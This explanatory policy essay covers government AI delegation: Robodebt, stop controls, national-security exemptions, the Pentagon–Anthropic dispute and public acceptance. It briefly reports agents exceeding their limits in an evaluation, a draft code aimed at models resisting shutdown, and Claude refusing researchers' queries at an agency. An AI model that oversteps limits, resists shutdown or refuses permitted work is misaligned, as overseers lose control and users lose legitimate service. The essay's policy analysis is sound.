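In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. The code would forbid them to resist correction or shutdown, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. A model that could finish a task only by breaking a rule would have to fail the task, Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports. Microsoft had not yet used the code in training. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) reports that the company opened a six-week consultation and planned to use a revised version to guide models from 2027.

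The concern behind the code is real, since agents exceeded their limits in a 2026 evaluation. But a code describes how a company wants its models to behave, and a government buying a model cannot tell from the code whether training has succeeded. The government would still want permissions that hold if the model misbehaves.

Obedience would not have helped with Robodebt either, because that program never resisted anyone. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's observation that once programmers had coded the rules, the system would stay in place until people changed them.

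### Whether a stop control gives false comfort

Defenders of stop controls say that even a late stop limits the damage. At its late-2016 pace, Robodebt sent out another 20,000 letters every week it kept running. Michigan's agency switched off its automatic fraud findings after 22 months, which was far too late to help about 40,000 people but protected those who would have been next. Defenders therefore consider a stop control necessary but not sufficient.

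Critics can answer that people do treat a stop control as sufficient. A minister who hears that officials can switch a system off at any time may approve one that he would otherwise reject. Then the service comes to depend on the system, the staff who knew the work leave, and stopping becomes too disruptive to consider. Li and colleagues repeat an old observation that automation takes away people's practice and leaves them with the hardest cases. After ten years the stop button still works, but there may be nobody left who can assess a claim by hand. Even an actual stop can falsely reassure people. Robodebt's 2017 pause ended with a report that ministers used as proof that the scheme was lawful.

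Both arguments are sound, and the critics' concern is a reason for agencies to rehearse a shutdown. An agency could switch the system off in one region for a day, count how many claims its staff decide without it, and see whether it can find and reverse a sample of the previous day's decisions. If it cannot find and reverse them, it should not tell a minister or a court that it has a working stop control.

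It could also set the trigger in advance, so that stopping does not depend on an official brave enough to give up the savings. For Robodebt, the rule might have been that no debts go out if fewer than half the people contacted respond. The response rate in the pilots would have triggered that rule in 2015, more than a year before the first mass mailing.

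## Does it matter that the state is the one using the system?

Michigan's unemployment agency seized people's wages and tax refunds to recover debts that its software had wrongly assigned to them. A private lender with the same faulty software would normally have had to win a court judgment first. The public interest criterion, which is whether a system's main users are agents of the state, is based on differences like this. Some people conclude from these differences that a government should delegate less to machines than a company may, while others conclude that it can safely delegate more.

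### Why a government might need tighter limits

A government can fine people, lock them up, deport them and take their children away. It is also often the only provider of a service. A tenant rejected by one letting agent's software can try another agent, but someone rejected by the national benefits agency has nowhere else to claim. *Promises and Pitfalls of Algorithm Use by State Authorities* draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that the state dominates people if they cannot contest decisions that substantially affect them. On this view, a secret risk model like the Dutch SyRI is objectionable even when its scores are right.

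A single system from a single supplier also makes the same mistake everywhere. In *AI and bureaucratic discretion* (2023), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh extends this point to attitudes. She argues that AI in government is often more like a street-level bureaucrat than a neutral tool for finding things out or a policymaker with built-in values, which is how most moral discussions treat it. She therefore thinks it is reasonable to ask what moral disposition it has. She concludes that these systems often act as indifferent bureaucrats and can make a whole agency's moral outlook too uniform.

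Suppose a benefits office has ten caseworkers, and a man misses an appointment because of a panic attack. A strict caseworker might cut his payment, a kind one might give him another date, and a tired one might do whatever takes least time. The outcome depends partly on luck, but he can ask to see someone else, and the kind caseworker can tell the strict one that she was unfair. If a program that records only "appointment missed" replaces all ten, he loses the money every time, and the office has no caseworkers left who could object.

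Indifference can also protect people. The Dutch grant officers gave girls less because they could sew, and a program that ignored sex would have treated the girls better. But Vredenburgh's concern about uniformity applies to the agency as a whole, so an agency could address it by using an indifferent program for some decisions and leaving others to officials with varied outlooks. Using a language model that responds sympathetically would not be enough, because its responses would favor the same kinds of people and overlook the same things in every office.

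The argument from uniformity is about monopoly. If nearly all lenders buy the same credit score, a borrower with a bad one is as stuck as the claimant. Governments are monopolists more often than companies are, so whether the state is using the system is a fair but imperfect guide to where the problem will occur.

### Why a government might be allowed to delegate more

A government agency may do only what the law permits, and it often has to give reasons. Courts, tribunals, ombudsmen and auditors can examine its decisions, and voters can remove the ministers in charge. A company can turn a customer away for almost any reason the law does not forbid, and its customers cannot vote out the chief executive. So if someone is going to score people, there is a case for preferring the state, because it has to answer for its decisions.

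Past cases give this argument some support. Judges struck down the law behind SyRI and several of the rules for South Africa's grant, and a royal commission obtained the Robodebt department's internal legal advice. Few private systems have faced comparable scrutiny. But in each case the scrutiny came after the harm, and Robodebt lasted more than four years despite lawyers, tribunals, an ombudsman and a general election.

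Elections give voters little control over software that politicians never discussed. *Promises and Pitfalls of Algorithm Use by State Authorities* points out that such systems often start at lower levels of administration. The police force in Durham, England, developed its own tool for predicting reoffending. American criminal courts adopted risk scores county by county, and states only later began to standardise them.

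Dependence on suppliers also weakens the argument. According to *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, UK public bodies have more than 1,500 AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion, and the value of such contracts grew by more than 800 per cent between 2018 and 2025. Officials who have to give reasons cannot do so if the supplier keeps its model's workings secret.

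The case for wider delegation therefore depends on whether the controls work for the decision in question. They are strongest where an agency publishes its rules, notifies the person affected and faces an independent tribunal, as with many benefit decisions, and weakest where people never learn that the state has made a decision about them, as with a secret watchlist. Both arguments support tight limits on the AI system when officials can do someone great harm and nobody can effectively stop them.

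### Three cases that strain the criterion

The criterion asks who mainly uses a system, which is not always the same as asking whose power the system serves.

| Case | Who operates the system? | Does it meet the criterion as worded? | Does the state use the output against someone who did not choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City chatbot that answers residents' legal questions | Residents | No | Not directly |
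| Contractor that scores benefit claimants for an agency | Company staff | No | Yes |
| Police force using a commercial product | Officers, though most of the product's customers are private | Unclear | Yes |

In 2024 the news site The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for business owners told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The chatbot has little authority, since it only supplies information to people who choose to consult it. But an employer has more reason to trust the city's chatbot than a private one, and a government that gave him the wrong advice might later punish him for following it. The city could promise not to fine anyone who relied on the chatbot in good faith. That would protect the employer but not the workers who lost their tips, so the city also needs to test the chatbot's answers and withdraw it if they are often wrong.

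The criterion has a more serious gap when the state uses a contractor. Suppose an agency pays a company to score claimants, the company's staff run the software, and the agency stops payments to everyone the company flags. The main users are private employees, so the agency could escape the criterion by outsourcing. The claimant still faces the same power but may lose some of the controls that justify trusting a government, because the company can refuse to disclose its method as a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice closed a similar gap in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

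With the police, the answer depends on whether one looks at the product or at how a particular force uses it. Most customers of a general-purpose chatbot are private, and a detective who uses it to correct her spelling raises no special concern. If she uses it to pick suspects from a list of everyone whose phone was near a burglary, it affects people who don't know it is being used. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes that the state authorise each use of a system separately, and reassess the system before anyone uses it for a new purpose. Under this proposal, correcting spelling and picking suspects would need separate authorisation.

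A better test than "main users are state agents" would be whether someone uses the output to exercise public power over a person who did not choose to be subject to it. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a 2026 proposal from a former Google DeepMind employee, comes close to this. It applies wherever the end user, in any kind of agency, exercises the government's coercive authority over people, which it defines as surveillance, investigation, detention, the use of force and depriving people of liberty. This covers the detective, but it covers the contractor only if the score feeds an investigation. A state can also do great harm by withholding money, as Michigan and South Africa did, so "public power" is a better term than "coercive authority".

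### The exemption for national security

If state power calls for tighter limits, the tightest should apply to soldiers, spies and border guards. Yet the main civilian rules exempt many military and national security systems. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, no matter who runs them. If the police also use such a system for ordinary crime, the Act applies to it. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 does not cover "national security systems", which include those used for intelligence, for commanding forces, or as an integral part of a weapon.

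There are good reasons to have separate rules for military and intelligence systems. A published assessment of a missile defence system could show an enemy where it fails, and a suspected spy cannot expect to be told that an algorithm has flagged him. These are reasons to keep assessments secret and use inspectors with security clearance, but they don't justify exempting the systems from rules.

The Biden administration wrote such rules in October 2024. Under the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), every federal use of AI came under either the civilian memorandum or the security framework. The framework banned some uses outright, including:

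- tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
- inferring someone's religion, race or politics from biometric data alone;
- making the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum;
- removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

For other high-impact uses, an agency had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and could use it only if the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, and the Pentagon and the intelligence services had to publish how many waivers were in force. Some of these rules were stricter than today's civilian rules, which do not require a person to make the final decision on a benefit claim.

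That framework no longer applies. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced the 2024 memorandum on AI and its associated guidance (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The new policy aims mainly to speed up adoption. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, it forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, whereas the 2024 list ruled out some uses that the law might have allowed.

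NSPM-11 also required the Pentagon to update its main directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, and required agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The contract requirement followed a public dispute with one supplier.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

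The department made its position general policy in January. In a memorandum on AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wrote that the department must use models free of usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications".

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Two days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose another supplier. But he objected to the two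 uses, for different reasons.

He thought autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but he objected to them mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to select and attack targets on their own. That objection weakens as models improve. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine those records into a picture of anyone's life, a problem that would get worse with better models.

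The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’*. The department objected to letting a company set the terms. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said those decisions belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives".

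Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the same case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects when a company supplies software that a mission depends on and keeps control over the software's lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be certain what it will do.

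On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Hegseth issued the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic said that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and sued.

### What the courts decided

Two courts reached opposite results on much the same record, under two different statutes.

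| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create a "supply chain risk"? | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person", with no need for bad intent |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Measures unlawful | Exclusion from the department's contracts upheld |

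The department had argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The California judge found it undisputed that once Anthropic delivers a model, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what the department asks it. The government had also complained that an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei had confirmed before the ban that the company did not object. The judge added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

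The appeals court thought the model itself could be the risk. As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency, and the court found it reasonable to fear a similar refusal during fighting. The California judge had given that incident less weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dissenting appeals judge thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

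Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the California court's order still blocks the broader measures, but that the department may keep Anthropic out of its own contracts. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

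The courts had to decide only how the government may treat a supplier that refuses to support AI surveillance or autonomous weapons, not whether the state should use AI for those purposes. The dispute does test the argument that a government can be trusted with more because law and elections restrain it. Hegseth's position relies on this argument, which is a serious one because a democracy should not leave its limits on warfare to whichever company writes the best software. But "any lawful use" is only as protective as the law and the department's own checks. Hegseth's January memorandum listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, argues that this makes oversight the exception rather than the baseline just when the contract language makes the government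 responsible for managing the risks.

A company's terms of use are a weak substitute for legislation. Anthropic could neither see nor prevent a breach of its limits, and the department could replace it. Within a day of Trump's order, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Amodei's complaint about purchased data is a complaint about the law, which a legislature could change for every supplier at once.

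### Red lines for force and surveillance

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* proposes terms a supplier could ask for until legislators act. These would set two limits on work for the military, the police, immigration authorities and intelligence agencies.

First, no system containing the company's AI may select and attack targets unless an identifiable person exercises appropriate control over each attack. That person must form an independent judgement of the target and the risk to civilians. A system that recommends targets too fast for anyone to evaluate them would fail this test even with an officer nominally in charge, so the requirement addresses a common weakness of human review. Defences against incoming missiles are exempt because nobody could approve each interception in time.

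The second limit bars the use of bulk data to profile or score people whom investigators have not already identified for individual reasons. The ban would also cover data bought from a broker. A judge would have to approve any analysis of an individual who is American or in the United States. Protection is weaker for foreigners abroad, and in war zones the military could use AI to identify unknown people. This limit combines two of the report's criteria, since it applies when a system models people and the state uses it to coerce them.

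A seven-member committee inside the company would review contracts. It could not block them, but the company's AI staff would learn from a yearly report how often managers had overruled it. This would give employees some leverage but the public very little. The committee's findings would be legally privileged, so someone harmed by the system could not obtain them in court. The proposal presents this privilege as an advantage for the company.

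The proposal also conflicts with American policy. It would have the company run AI for targeting and profiling on its own cloud servers, with the power to monitor and suspend it. NSPM-11 requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that national security agencies rely on. Both sides want someone to be able to stop the system, but they disagree about who. A commander has good reason not to give a supplier that power, but if only the department using a system can stop it, nobody outside the department can stop an abuse. A court or an independent inspector could hold the power instead, though neither the proposal nor NSPM-11 provides for this.

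### What people accept

Surveys find the public wary of AI. Mackenzie-Gray Scott reports that most people are uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. He cites a British survey by the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 72 per cent of people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and a YouGov poll in which 87 per cent would back a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. But these questions are general, and someone who dislikes "AI decisions" may not mind a computer renewing her parking permit.

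Experiments that vary the details of a decision are more informative. For *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023), Horvath, James and colleagues asked people in Britain to compare imaginary systems for processing visas and parking permits. People were more willing to accept a system if it had more human involvement, made fewer errors and let applicants appeal. They also preferred systems with no private company involved, which suggests that many people distinguish the state from its contractors.

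In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) also varied the importance of the decision. People's view of an algorithm's legitimacy depended on how much was at stake, and human oversight helped most in important decisions such as those about parole, policing and health care. People judged human decision-makers more harshly than algorithms for the same mistakes.

Explaining a decision can increase trust, but not reliably. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested reactions to a refused visa and to a suspicion of welfare fraud. Giving reasons for the decision increased trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection did, but the effects differed between the two cases.

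People object more strongly to AI systems making political decisions on their own. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Starke and Lünich had 572 people assess decisions by EU politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. Participants tended to regard the AI system as illegitimate when it decided alone. When politicians and AI decided together, participants rated the process and its results no worse than when politicians decided alone.

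### Why acceptance does not make a decision legitimate

Waldman and Martin found that human oversight made algorithms seem more legitimate even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. An agency could therefore win acceptance for a system by adding a reviewer who catches no errors, and probably even by adding one who introduces more errors than she removes.

Most people who answer surveys about a system are also not affected by it. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 adults about a system that scores claims for a benefit by fraud risk, and 30 of them claim that benefit. If all 30 object and 90 per cent of the others approve, overall approval will be 87 per cent. The 30 may still have sound objections, which majority approval does not answer.

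Approval also depends on what people know. Many Australians who received Robodebt letters paid, and presumably some assumed the government had calculated the debts correctly. Their payments did not make the debts lawful, just as most people's dislike of paying tax does not make a tax unlawful. A decision's legitimacy depends on whether the law authorised it, whether the person could contest it, and whether someone is accountable for it, none of which opinion polls measure.

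Public acceptance still has practical consequences. Flint stopped using its pipe-finding tool because residents objected, and people who distrust an agency's software may stop applying for benefits they are entitled to. A legislature deciding what to delegate therefore has good reason to find out what people will accept, and especially to ask those who will be subject to the system.
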